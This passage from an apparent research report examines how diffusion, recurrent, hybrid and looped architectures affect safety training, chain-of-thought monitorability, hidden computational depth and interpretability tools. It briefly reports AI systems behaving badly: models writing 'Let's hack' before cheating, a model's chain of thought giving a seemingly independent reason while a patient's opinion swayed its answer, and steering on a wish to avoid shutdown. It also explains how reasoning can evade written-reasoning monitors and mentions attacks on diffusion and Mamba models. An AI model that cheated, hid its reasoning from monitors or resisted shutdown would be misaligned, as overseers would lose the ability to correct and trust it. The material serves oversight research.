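A diffusion model does provide a lower bound on the log-probability of an answer. To estimate this bound, developers hide each token of the answer with probability t, have the model predict the hidden tokens, add up the log-probabilities of the correct ones and divide by t. The bound is the average of this result over all values of t from 0 to 1 and all ways of hiding the tokens. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each log-probability in the DPO loss with this bound.

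They could only estimate the average from a few random samples, and the noise distorts the loss even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose the true value inside σ is 0, so the loss should be 0.69. If the estimate is +3 half the time and −3 the other half, the losses are 0.05 and 3.05, which average 1.55.

Zhu and colleagues reduced the noise in three ways. They took more samples for each answer, used a different masking level for each sample, and used the same masks for the model and its frozen copy, so that much of the noise cancels. The table shows the effect on the variance of the value inside σ and on two benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Arena-Hard (difficult requests from users):

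| Samples per answer | Masking levels | Shared masks | Variance | GSM8K | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | – | 78.6 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 1 | yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 4 | yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 13.9 |
| 4 | 4 | no | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 8 | yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 14.3 |

Eight samples took about eight times as much computation as one, but the whole stage used less than 0.5% of the computation used for pretraining. The noise also did less damage than expected from the variances. One sample was enough for most of the improvement on Arena-Hard, and the noisiest setting scored highest on that benchmark. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate masks may have exposed the model to more varied data.

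Later developers applied the same idea to much larger models. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes DPO with 1.5 million preference pairs for a family of diffusion models with up to 100 billion parameters. These models write one block of tokens after another and use diffusion only within each block. As *DARE* (2026) explains, the log-probability of an answer is then a sum over blocks, so only the part inside each block needs a bound. If each block were a single token, the model would be autoregressive and the log-probability could be computed exactly.

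### Reinforcement learning with a bound

A lower bound is less useful when training has to make an answer less likely. Suppose a bad answer has a true log-probability of −40 and a bound of −45. Training could push the bound down to −60 while the true value stayed at −40, leaving the model just as likely to give the bad answer. *SPG* (2025) deals with this by raising the lower bound for good answers and lowering an upper bound for bad ones.

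Researchers disagree about how much the gap between the bound and the true value matters. Zhu and colleagues consider it negligible for a well-trained model, and note that DPO's loss compares differences, which helps errors cancel. *GDSD* (2026) calls the gap non-negligible and warns that the mismatch between training and actual generation can make training collapse. Both may be right for their own setting, because Zhu and colleagues went through a fixed set of preference pairs once, while reinforcement learning keeps generating new answers from the updated model, so errors have more chances to build up.

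Several methods avoid the bound or improve it. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* favours recording the path the model actually took to each answer. The probability of that path is easy to calculate and gives an exact estimate of the gradient without adding up all the other paths. *GDSD* replaces the probability with a form of distillation in which the model learns from an improved version of its own predictions. *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps the bound but traces most of its noise to the random choice of t, so it uses fixed values instead.

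*LLaDA2.1* (2026) reports that noise and heavy computation had limited earlier reinforcement learning on diffusion models to small experiments. Its developers scaled it up by calculating the bounds for all blocks of an answer in parallel. The missing probability has therefore complicated preference training on diffusion models and somewhat increased the computation it needs, but has not prevented it.

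### Where a refusal begins

A model with better benchmark scores won't necessarily refuse harmful requests. In autoregressive models, a refusal often depends heavily on the first few tokens of the answer, a weakness called shallow alignment. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an answer that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. LSTMs and Mamba models also generate text from left to right, so they would probably have the same weakness.

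A diffusion model need not settle the beginning of an answer first. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) found that common refusal words became the model's most confident prediction mostly in the early steps and near the beginning of the answer. Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, found that tokens in the middle of the answer mattered more for its overall safety than the first ones, and used reinforcement learning to train refusals there. These findings are compatible because the place where refusal words usually appear need not be the place that most affects the safety of the whole answer.

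Diffusion models can fill in text in any order, which also gives attackers more places to insert harmful material. In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) therefore trained two diffusion models to produce an end-of-text token at any masked position where harmful content would otherwise appear. This stopped nearly all attacks of a kind that had usually succeeded before. Developers can train diffusion models to refuse, but they may have to supervise the whole answer, not just its opening.

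State-space models may have weaknesses of their own. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) examines one that involves the recurrent state. It uses a Mamba model and a transformer of the same size, both trained on the same data and neither fine-tuned.

### Matched comparisons

The best way to find out whether architecture affects alignment training would be to give two models that differ only in architecture the same training and then test their behaviour. IBM came close with its Granite 4.0 models, which include both transformers and hybrids. The hybrids have four attention layers, and their other 28 or 36 layers use Mamba-2, Dao and Gu's simplified version of Mamba. Soule and Bergmann write in *IBM Granite 4.0* that all the models were trained on data from the same collection of 22 trillion tokens and went through the same post-training (everything after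 pretraining).

Two model cards, IBM's *granite 4.0 h micro* and IBM's *granite 4.0 h 1b*, give scores for three pairs of similar size. SALAD-Bench and AttaQ test safety, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Each cell gives the transformer's score first and the hybrid's second:

| Approximate parameters | SALAD-Bench | AttaQ | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 97.12 / 96.55 | 82.53 / 81.76 | 55.40 / 61.63 |
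| 1.5 billion | 93.44 / 96.40 | 85.26 / 82.85 | 77.38 / 78.53 |
| 3 billion | 97.06 / 96.28 | 86.05 / 84.44 | 82.31 / 84.32 |

The hybrids followed instructions better in every pair and got slightly lower safety scores in five of the six comparisons. The safety differences are all below three points, and with one model of each kind at each size, they could easily be due to chance. A larger hybrid with 7 billion parameters scored 86.61 on AttaQ, higher than any of the transformers in the table. If replacing most of the attention layers made safety training much less effective, the hybrids should have scored much lower. The pairs aren't perfectly matched, though, since the transformers use position codes and the hybrids don't. The two smaller pairs also came out a few weeks after Soule and Bergmann described the shared training.

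*Olmo Hybrid* offered a similar opportunity. It describes a hybrid with 7 billion parameters that was trained to be as comparable as possible to an existing transformer, Olmo 3, and then given most of the same post-training. The data for instruction training and DPO were identical, but the earlier stage, which taught the models to reason at length, included some extra examples of tool use for the hybrid. The hybrid remained better at questions that test knowledge but fell behind on long reasoning. Its results also depended on the settings of the software that ran it, so immature tools may explain some of the shortfall. The paper did not assess safety.

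*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ranks a hybrid, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, among the three safest of 32 models, alongside two transformers from OpenAI. This shows that a hybrid can do well on safety tests, but the models differ in too many other ways for the ranking to isolate the effect of architecture.

Matched comparisons of alignment are even harder to find for models without any attention, and for diffusion models. The two small models that Vicentino compared weren't trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, so they can't be used to compare alignment. IBM's hybrids still have some attention, so we can't rule out from their scores that a few attention layers are important for safety training. Testing that would require giving a purely recurrent model the same post-training as a transformer. Olmo's training code and post-training data are public, so other researchers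 could run this experiment without building everything themselves.

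## Readable reasoning and the depth of hidden computation

Most leading models write out a chain of thought before they answer a hard question. Developers use other AI systems to read this text and flag signs of cheating or of plans nobody asked for. These checks depend on a model's monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can tell what the model is doing from its chain of thought and its actions. IBM's hybrids scored much like its transformers on safety tests. Monitorability could depend more on architecture than those scores do, because a transformer can do very long reasoning only in the text it writes.

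### Why a transformer has to write things down

A transformer with 60 layers produces each token in 60 stages. Information can move up from one layer to the next, and attention can carry it forward to later positions, but the result of a late layer can get back to an early one only through the text. The model writes a token, which then enters the first layer along with everything before it. For a calculation that needs several hundred layers in a row, the model must therefore write intermediate results in its chain of thought.

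This is the central argument of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose 41 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They expect many of the most serious kinds of misbehaviour to require enough planning that some of the reasoning has to appear in writing, but they leave open whether all of these kinds do.

The argument covers only reasoning that a model has to write down. A model may also write out steps it could have done internally, because training has made that a habit. Korbak and colleagues call these two reasons for writing necessity and propensity, and only necessity comes from the architecture. Monitors have caught models that wrote "Let's hack" before cheating on a task, but nobody knows how many of those models needed to write anything, so these cases can't show how much the monitors' success depends on the transformer.

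### Counting the steps

The number of layers is a crude measure of how much a model can work out between tokens, since an attention layer does far more than a step that rescales some numbers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a more exact measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation in a system that doesn't pass through something humans can read.

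The depth of a network's computation is the number of steps in its longest chain of elementary operations, where each operation has at most two inputs and needs the result of the one before. Operations that don't need each other's results count as simultaneous. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs, then one. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

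Suppose a tiny network has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights, adds the results in two rounds and applies the function, which takes four steps. The output takes three steps, one for multiplication and two for addition. The depth is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

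Strictly, the depth of a network is that of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so published figures are upper bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated them by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, counting every input and output token as readable:

| Model | Bound for a text of T tokens | Bound at maximum length |
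|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model. That model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep, because developers used most of the extra parameters to widen the layers, which adds little depth.

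Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates a bound in seconds from a network's code, before anyone trains it. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the ones calculated by hand. For a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters, the bound was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. That model also had fewer layers, so the experts may not explain the whole difference.

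### Attention, recurrence and hidden thoughts

The same method shows how depth grows in other architectures. For L layers, T tokens and internal vectors of D entries, leaving out constant factors, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give:

Transformer: O(L(log T + log D))

Classical recurrent network: O((L + T) log D)

Latent reasoning: O(L × T_c × (log T + log D))

Each layer of a transformer adds up numbers across the T positions in the text and across the D entries of a vector, which takes about log T and log D steps respectively. The layers run one after another, and after L layers the model writes a token, which ends the chain of hidden computation.

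In a recurrent network such as an LSTM, a hidden chain can go up to the next layer or sideways to the next token's state. It can go up at most L times but sideways once for every token. The words the network writes along the way don't interrupt the chain, because the network also passes its hidden state directly from one token to the next.

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning done in a model's internal states instead of in text. In the design that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse, the model feeds the vector from its last layer straight back into the first, without choosing a word. The model has T_c of these hidden thoughts, and each adds a pass through all the layers.

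For a model with 60 layers and vectors of 8,192 entries, working on 100,000 tokens, the base-2 logarithm of the width is 13 and that of the text length is about 16.6.

Transformer: 60 × (16.6 + 13) ≈ 1,800 steps

Recurrent network: (60 + 100,000) × 13 ≈ 1.3 million steps

The recurrent network can do a hidden calculation more than 700 times as long as the transformer's. At a million tokens, its depth would be about 13 million and the transformer's about 2,000. These figures leave out constants, so they are useful for comparing these designs but not for comparing them with the Gemma models.

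Only some recurrent rivals would have deprived overseers of this advantage. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that Mamba is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer, even though developers usually run it one token at a time. Depth depends on the function a network computes, not on how a particular program computes it. Because Mamba's updates are linear, the pairwise method used in training can process 100,000 of them in about 17 rounds. An LSTM's updates are nonlinear and have no such shortcut in general.

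Combining two Mamba updates takes only a few operations, because each entry of the state has its own multiplier. With constants dropped, a Mamba version of the example has about the same depth as the transformer. For DeltaNet, combining two updates means multiplying two matrices. If they have 128 rows and columns, as in Kimi K3, every entry of the product is a sum of 128 terms, which takes seven steps. The depth is then

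60 × (16.6 × 7 + 13) ≈ 7,800 steps

This is more than four times the transformer's depth but less than 1% of the LSTM's, and a cleverer circuit might lower it.

Redwood Research places Kimi K3 in this middle range. K3 is much deeper per layer than a standard transformer. Redwood considers this somewhat concerning, but less so than the same depth reached by stacking ordinary layers. By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in text is deeper than 17,000 steps.

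The important difference for overseers is therefore whether a model updates its state linearly or nonlinearly. Mamba and DeltaNet work without attention, but their updates are linear, so long reasoning would still have had to appear in writing if either had taken the transformer's place. That would not have been guaranteed with LSTMs, whose updates are nonlinear.

### Whether fast training favours readable reasoning

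The updates that combine in pairs are also the ones that GPUs can train on quickly, because a shallow computation is one that many processors can finish in a short time by working together.

Merrill and Sabharwal made this link in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). They proved that transformers with realistic numerical precision can solve only the highly parallel problems in the class TC⁰. This also limits how transformers and Mamba track a changing state. They attributed the limit to the transformer's parallel design and reasoned that any other network trained at massive scale would probably be similarly limited.

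Merrill and Sabharwal saw the restriction as a drawback, since a parallel network can compute less, but it is useful to an overseer because a language model that can't do a long calculation internally has to write it down. If their reasoning is right, the chips of the 2010s favoured shallow networks whichever architecture won, and readable reasoning was less of an accident than the transformer itself. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay made a similar argument.

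In Apple's ParaRNN project, Danieli and colleagues trained LSTMs in parallel while keeping their updates nonlinear, which seems to break the link between parallel training and shallow computation. But their success also suggests that the trained networks were shallower than the formula for recurrent networks allows. Three corrections by Newton's method were enough, and each combines linear approximations of the updates in pairs, which takes about 11 rounds for a text of 2,048 tokens. Each layer therefore needs about 33 rounds instead of 2,048 consecutive steps. If those rounds give nearly the same states as the consecutive steps, a fairly shallow circuit can do nearly everything the layer does.

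An LSTM that used long hidden chains would probably need more corrections, which would slow its training again. The trade-off would then survive in a weaker form. Developers could build a deep network, but it would train quickly only while it behaved like a shallow one. Danieli and colleagues trained on ordinary text, so their result doesn't show what an LSTM would learn from reinforcement learning on problems that take hours to solve.

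Reinforcement learning also weakens the link. In this stage a model generates its own answers one token at a time, so a network that must run in sequence is at less of a disadvantage than in pretraining. The blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that recurrent designs become more practical as developers move computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Hardware might therefore have favoured readable reasoners in 2018 without continuing to do so.

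### Looped transformers and latent reasoning

Parallel training also does little to discourage adding depth through the layers instead of along the text. A looped transformer passes each token through the same layers several times before choosing the next word, but it can still process all the positions in a text together during training. The best-known example, which Geiping and colleagues described in 2025, can run up to 64 loops.

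Two passes through 60 layers are no deeper than one pass through 120, so a looped model isn't necessarily harder to oversee than an ordinary one. But developers can more easily increase its depth later. In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers is part of the design, and adding layers slows all of pretraining. With a looped model, developers may be able to add loops after training, perhaps with a little further training to adapt the model. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, compared this to a dial that a company could set low at first and turn up under competitive pressure.

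Ordinary scaling increases depth much more slowly. Redwood Research found that the depth of open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of their active parameters, so a model with 16 times the active parameters is about twice as deep. From this and the growth of training compute, it estimates that depth grows about 22% a year. Running every layer twice would add as much depth as three or four years of that growth. It is unclear whether using dozens of loops in a very large model would be worth the computation.

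Latent reasoning increases depth much further. The hidden thoughts described earlier come from COCONUT, which Hao and colleagues proposed in 2024. The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2026, passes an internal state along beside the text, so it can write an ordinary chain of thought while a longer calculation continues in parallel. Redwood Research considers scaled-up versions of such designs especially concerning.

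The table applies the same rough count to all these designs, with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 entries and 100,000 tokens. The looped models repeat every layer, and the last row assumes 1,000 consecutive hidden thoughts.

| Design | Approximate hidden depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 1,800 |
| Mamba | 1,800 |
| Transformer, 2 loops | 3,600 |
| DeltaNet | 7,800 |
| Transformer, 64 loops | 114,000 |
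| LSTM | 1.3 million |
| Latent reasoning | 1.8 million |

Latent reasoning is harder to train in parallel than looping, because each hidden thought can't be computed until the previous one has passed through every layer. A developer could avoid most of this problem by pretraining an ordinary transformer and adding the hidden thoughts afterwards, in which case the transformer would have led to a successor whose reasoning is less readable.

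Memory can have a similar effect in any of these architectures. Some AI systems keep written notes between tasks, which adds no hidden depth. If a system instead stored internal vectors and built on them each time it retrieved them, the hidden chain of computation would continue from one task to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that neither the number of layers nor the length of the text would then limit the chain's length.

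### GPT-6 Astra

These concerns became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The news site The Information had reported that the model used "recurrent depth", a form of looping. According to Fortune (2026), the report worried safety experts, while several OpenAI researchers criticised the report. OpenAI has not published the architecture. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the computational depth of its current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

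That statement is consistent with a larger change from one model to the next. Redwood Research thinks the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the main tests, a second model serves as a monitor and has to determine, for example, whether a hint changed Astra's answer, which theorem Astra used in a proof, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score depends on both how many real cases the monitor catches and how many innocent ones it clears, so a monitor can't do well by flagging everything.

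The monitor did worse on Astra's chains of thought than on Sol's at most lengths. Most of the overall drop came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap mostly closed but remained in two test settings. In one, about health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason.

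The monitor did better with Astra than with Sol when it saw only their actions and final answers. In some tests, Astra's answers revealed more about what had influenced them. But when the monitor saw everything the models had written, Astra usually scored lower again.

Astra writes less partly because it can do more without writing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures this by how long people need for the tasks that Astra can solve without written reasoning. It estimates that Astra can solve half of the tasks that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes, compared with three minutes for GPT-5.5. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, accuracy rose from 1% to 55%.

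The time estimate is rough. Astra got almost everything right on ten of the benchmarks, and there were too few long tasks to show where it would start to fail. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. For the main set of short-answer tasks, this lowered the estimate from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 was also wide, from under a minute to about an hour. The UK AI Security Institute separately estimated 30 minutes for Astra, but only on mathematics.

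Subramani ran a smaller test with 24 prompts, mostly questions that require combining several facts. One prompt asked for a chemical element. To get its atomic number, the models had to work out which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name and count the letters in his surname. Without writing anything before the answer, Astra was correct every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the national capital furthest downstream on the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero.

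Subramani suspects that looping helps with such questions more than its depth would suggest. If a model stores a fact in its early layers, it can't look that fact up once an answer has passed those layers, but a second loop lets it try again. The hypothesis comes from an informal test, and Subramani had no access to Astra's design.

Even doubling a model's depth might matter a good deal. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a comparison of open models in which having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with a doubling of the time horizon without written reasoning. At that rate, twice the layers would multiply the horizon by about six, raising GPT-5.5's from three minutes to about 19. This is close to the estimate for Astra, but the match is probably partly luck. The post's author has little confidence in the exact rate and expects repeated layers to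 help less than new ones.

Other explanations are plausible. Raschka notes that looping doesn't suppress written reasoning by itself, and that a larger ordinary model could also need fewer written steps. OpenAI is fairly confident that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over the wording of its chain of thought, but the system card doesn't rule out architecture as a cause of the drop in monitorability. Pachocki has said that monitorability is declining for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Redwood Research thinks greater depth could still be a significant cause. Outsiders can't separate these explanations without a version of Astra that differs only in architecture.

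### What a depth limit can establish

A network may not have learned to use all the depth its architecture allows. Merrill and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network that learned to follow swaps through sequences of every length they tested, so a network can learn to use a long hidden chain. But following swaps repeats one small operation, which is very different from forming a plan. An LSTM with a possible depth of 1.3 million might use only a tiny part of it for anything that would worry an overseer.

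The count can also be high for trivial reasons. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a repeated rescaling of 16 numbers adds about 12,200 steps across the 61 layers. The rescaling has no learned parameters and couldn't carry out dangerous reasoning, so Redwood Research treats the high count as a flaw in its measure.

A low limit does not guarantee that a design is safe either. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute asked specialists in circuit complexity about arguments of this kind. They told him that little can be concluded from a limit on depth unless it is very low, and he considers limits in the hundreds far too loose. By this standard, ordinary transformers may already be deep enough for some hidden reasoning that matters. Opaque serial depth is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for certifying their safety.

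Written reasoning must also be understandable, and that depends mostly on training. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle give its tokens entirely different meanings from ours. They think current models mostly use words as people do because they were pretrained on human text. A transformer trained only on games would have the same shallow layers, but its intermediate symbols might mean nothing to a reader. Reinforcement learning could gradually make a language model's reasoning unreadable too, because it rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers whether or not people can follow it.

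Redwood Research deliberately leaves such drift out of its measure. Tokens count as readable if the model first learned them from human text or other media that people understand, even if its chain of thought later becomes garbled. This lets a company calculate the depth before training begins, but a model with a low depth can still be hard to read. New tokens do not count as readable if developers add them with no human meaning and train the model to reason with them, even though this hardly changes the architecture.

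Diffusion models raise a similar problem. If every partly finished draft counts as readable, their hidden computation is only as deep as one pass through the network, however many times they revise the text. This applies to LLaDA, which passes only tokens between steps, but not to DiffusionGemma, which also passes an internal state. Even for models like LLaDA, Redwood Research suspects that people would find thousands of words changing at once harder to follow than an argument written in order.

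The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body for developers of advanced AI, recommends preferring architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, other things being equal, until interpretability can offer similar insight. By Redwood's analysis, Mamba would satisfy this preference almost as well as a transformer, and Kimi K3 somewhat less well. A model that used large-scale latent reasoning would not satisfy it, even with attention in every layer.

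## Features, probes and steering in other architectures

If a model can reason at length without writing anything down, overseers have to look for the reasoning in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Most interpretability tools for transformers work on the residual stream, a vector for each token that passes up through the layers. Each layer adds its output to this vector:

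h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Layer ℓ adds F_ℓ(h_ℓ) to its input vector h_ℓ. F_ℓ can contain attention, a Mamba layer or an LSTM, so a tool that uses only the residual stream might work on any network with this structure.

### Four tools and what they assume

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. The usual kind is linear, which means it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. This assumes that a flat boundary can separate the activations for true statements from those for false ones. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

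Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a steering vector to its activations. To find one, they collect pairs of prompts that end in opposite choices and subtract the average activations for one choice from those for the other. If the averages were (3, 1) for answers that flatter the user and (1, 2) for answers that don't, the steering vector would be (2, −1). Adding it should make the model flatter users more, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect. The method assumes that a behaviour corresponds to roughly the same direction in every context, and that later layers respond when activations are shifted in that direction.

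The tuned lens turns the activations h_ℓ at an intermediate layer ℓ into a prediction of the next token. An older version, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step directly to h_ℓ, as if the remaining layers added nothing. The tuned lens first replaces h_ℓ with A_ℓh_ℓ + b_ℓ, where the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ are trained to bring the prediction close to the model's final one. Both lenses assume that the layers gradually refine a prediction in a shared vector, which a stack of LSTM layers without shortcut connections doesn't have.

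A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that nobody has to choose in advance. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, describe it as a modern form of dictionary learning. It approximates a vector h as Dz, where D is a large dictionary of directions and z lists how much of each to use. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

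where the entries of z are never negative. The first term penalises errors, and the second makes the autoencoder use few features at a time. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature to work out what it stands for. The method assumes that features are directions, that there may be far more of them than activations, and that only a few are present at once.

### The tools on Mamba and RWKV

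None of these assumptions involves attention. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested steering and the tuned lens on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent networks that can be trained in parallel. They tested probes only on Mamba and did not test sparse autoencoders. Their closest comparison was between a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and BTLM, a transformer with 3 billion, because both were trained on the same dataset.

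The steering tests used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and a wish to avoid being shut down. Steering had the largest effect in the middle layers of every model. In Mamba, it changed the probability of the chosen behaviour by at most 15 percentage points, compared with 20 in BTLM, and it barely affected flattery and refusal. RWKV, at 7 billion parameters, responded less than Meta's Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more predictably, since stronger steering didn't always have a larger effect on Llama 2. RWKV and Llama 2 were trained on different data, so the difference may not come from their architecture.

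In a recurrent network, researchers can also steer by changing the state. Paulo and colleagues computed a steering vector from the state in the same way, by subtracting averages. Ordinary steering adds a vector at every token the model writes, but a change to the state persists, so they could add the vector once, just before the reply. When they asked RWKV for a story about dogs and added the difference between the states for "Use French" and "Write in English", the model wrote in French about a dog.

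Steering through both the state and the residual stream usually had a slightly larger effect than steering through either alone. The combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two, probably because changing the residual stream already changes the state. For Mamba's answers about avoiding shutdown, the combination was slightly worse. The compressed state therefore made steering more convenient, but did not make recurrent models much easier to control.

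The tuned lens worked on both architectures. Its predictions improved from layer to layer, as in transformers, and were better than the logit lens's. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lens returned the input token instead of predicting the next one. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba using the same vectors for input and output tokens, which is unrelated to recurrence.

Their probing experiment is the most relevant to oversight. They trained versions of each model to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob, where the model's own answers were unreliable. They also tested whether unusual probe outputs could reveal that a prompt was about Bob. The scores below give the chance that the method ranks a random positive example above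 a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5:

| Test | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Correct answer, difference of averages | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Recognising Bob, logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Recognising Bob, difference of averages | 0.82 | 0.85 |

On average across tasks, probes found the correct answer slightly more often in Mamba than in the transformer and recognised Bob slightly less often. Scores varied far more between tasks than between architectures. Probes using the difference of averages scored 0.98 on sentiment in Mamba and 0.97 in the transformer, but were close to chance in both on squaring numbers.

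### Looking inside the recurrent state

Paulo and colleagues worked on the residual stream, except in the state-steering experiments. A recurrent network also stores information in its state, and Barez and colleagues list how it does so as an open question. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that the recurrent layers in hybrid models help determine what the attention layers look up, so a tool that follows only attention would miss part of the process.

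An ordinary sparse autoencoder doesn't fit this kind of memory well because its features are single vectors, while a Gated DeltaNet layer writes grids of numbers into its state. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, therefore trained an autoencoder whose features are grids of the same form. At each position tested in a small hybrid Qwen model, Young replaced what the layer had written with the strongest learned feature and let the model continue. In 92.4% of cases, this kept the model's predictions closer to the originals than deleting the entry did. In a small Mamba-2 model, the figure was 88.1%.

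Young also derived a formula for how adding a small grid to the memory changes the score of a token later on:

change in score ≈ G × (match with the later query) × (match with the token's output vector)

G is the product of the forget gates since the addition. If every gate is 0.95 and ten tokens have passed, G is about 0.60. With matches of 2 and 0.5, the score rises by 0.60, which multiplies the token's odds by about 1.8. The formula closely predicted the measured changes for the eight features in the test.

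Young also steered the model by writing directions into its memory at three consecutive positions, at three times the usual strength. The directions favoured tokens that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th. These tokens then appeared in every continuation, compared with a third before. Young believes this is the first steering of its kind in a recurrent layer, although Paulo and colleagues had steered Mamba and RWKV through their states two years earlier.

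The method isn't yet dependable. Of the 2,048 features in the main example, only 316 remained active on new text. When Young trained the autoencoder again from different random weights, fewer than 1% of the individual features closely matched those from the first run. In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the learned features did no better than chance in the replacement test.

### Similar features in different networks

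A tool can work on two networks with quite different features, but whether findings about one apply to the other depends on how similar those features are. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak claim, that networks learn similar computations, from a strong one, that their internal representations converge too. They find less support for the strong claim and warn that measures of similarity can be fragile.

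Early evidence of features in other architectures came from individual units. OpenAI's recurrent network for product reviews had a unit that tracked sentiment, and in 2015 and 2016 other researchers found units in recurrent networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described curve detectors in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies images. Each detector responds to curved edges at a particular angle, and similar ones appear in several other convolutional networks. These examples show that recognisable features don't require attention. But the image networks were all trained on photographs, so their shared curve detectors could come from the photographs as easily as from similarities in their design.

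In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared whole sets of features in the transformer Pythia-160M and a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer of both models, and recorded how strongly every feature responded to a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature with the highest correlation. A correlation of 1 means two features rise and fall together perfectly.

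A score like this needs a standard of comparison, because even two autoencoders trained on the same model don't find exactly the same features. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared Pythia with a copy trained from a different random start, and compared two autoencoders trained on one Pythia model:

| Comparison with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Same model, new autoencoder | 0.81 |
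| Pythia trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average feature similarity by only 0.02 more than changing the random start did. Individual neurons, by contrast, had almost no counterparts in the other architecture. The features also appeared in a similar order across the layers. For example, a feature in the third of Pythia's 12 layers was most likely to have its match around the sixth of Mamba's 24. A repeat with RWKV supported the same conclusions.

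However, the closest matches were mostly the simplest features, such as one that responds only to a particular word or punctuation mark. Any network that reads the same tokens is likely to have those. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, including when both models were transformers. Two features can respond to the same theme but differ in which examples activate them most, so a moderate correlation doesn't rule out a shared meaning. Still, the evidence of similarity is weaker for complex features, which probably matter more to alignment researchers.

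Nagaraj (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, using Mamba and an even smaller Pythia, and called the result preliminary. None of these studies compared models as large as the ones people use as assistants.

### When position is a matter of size

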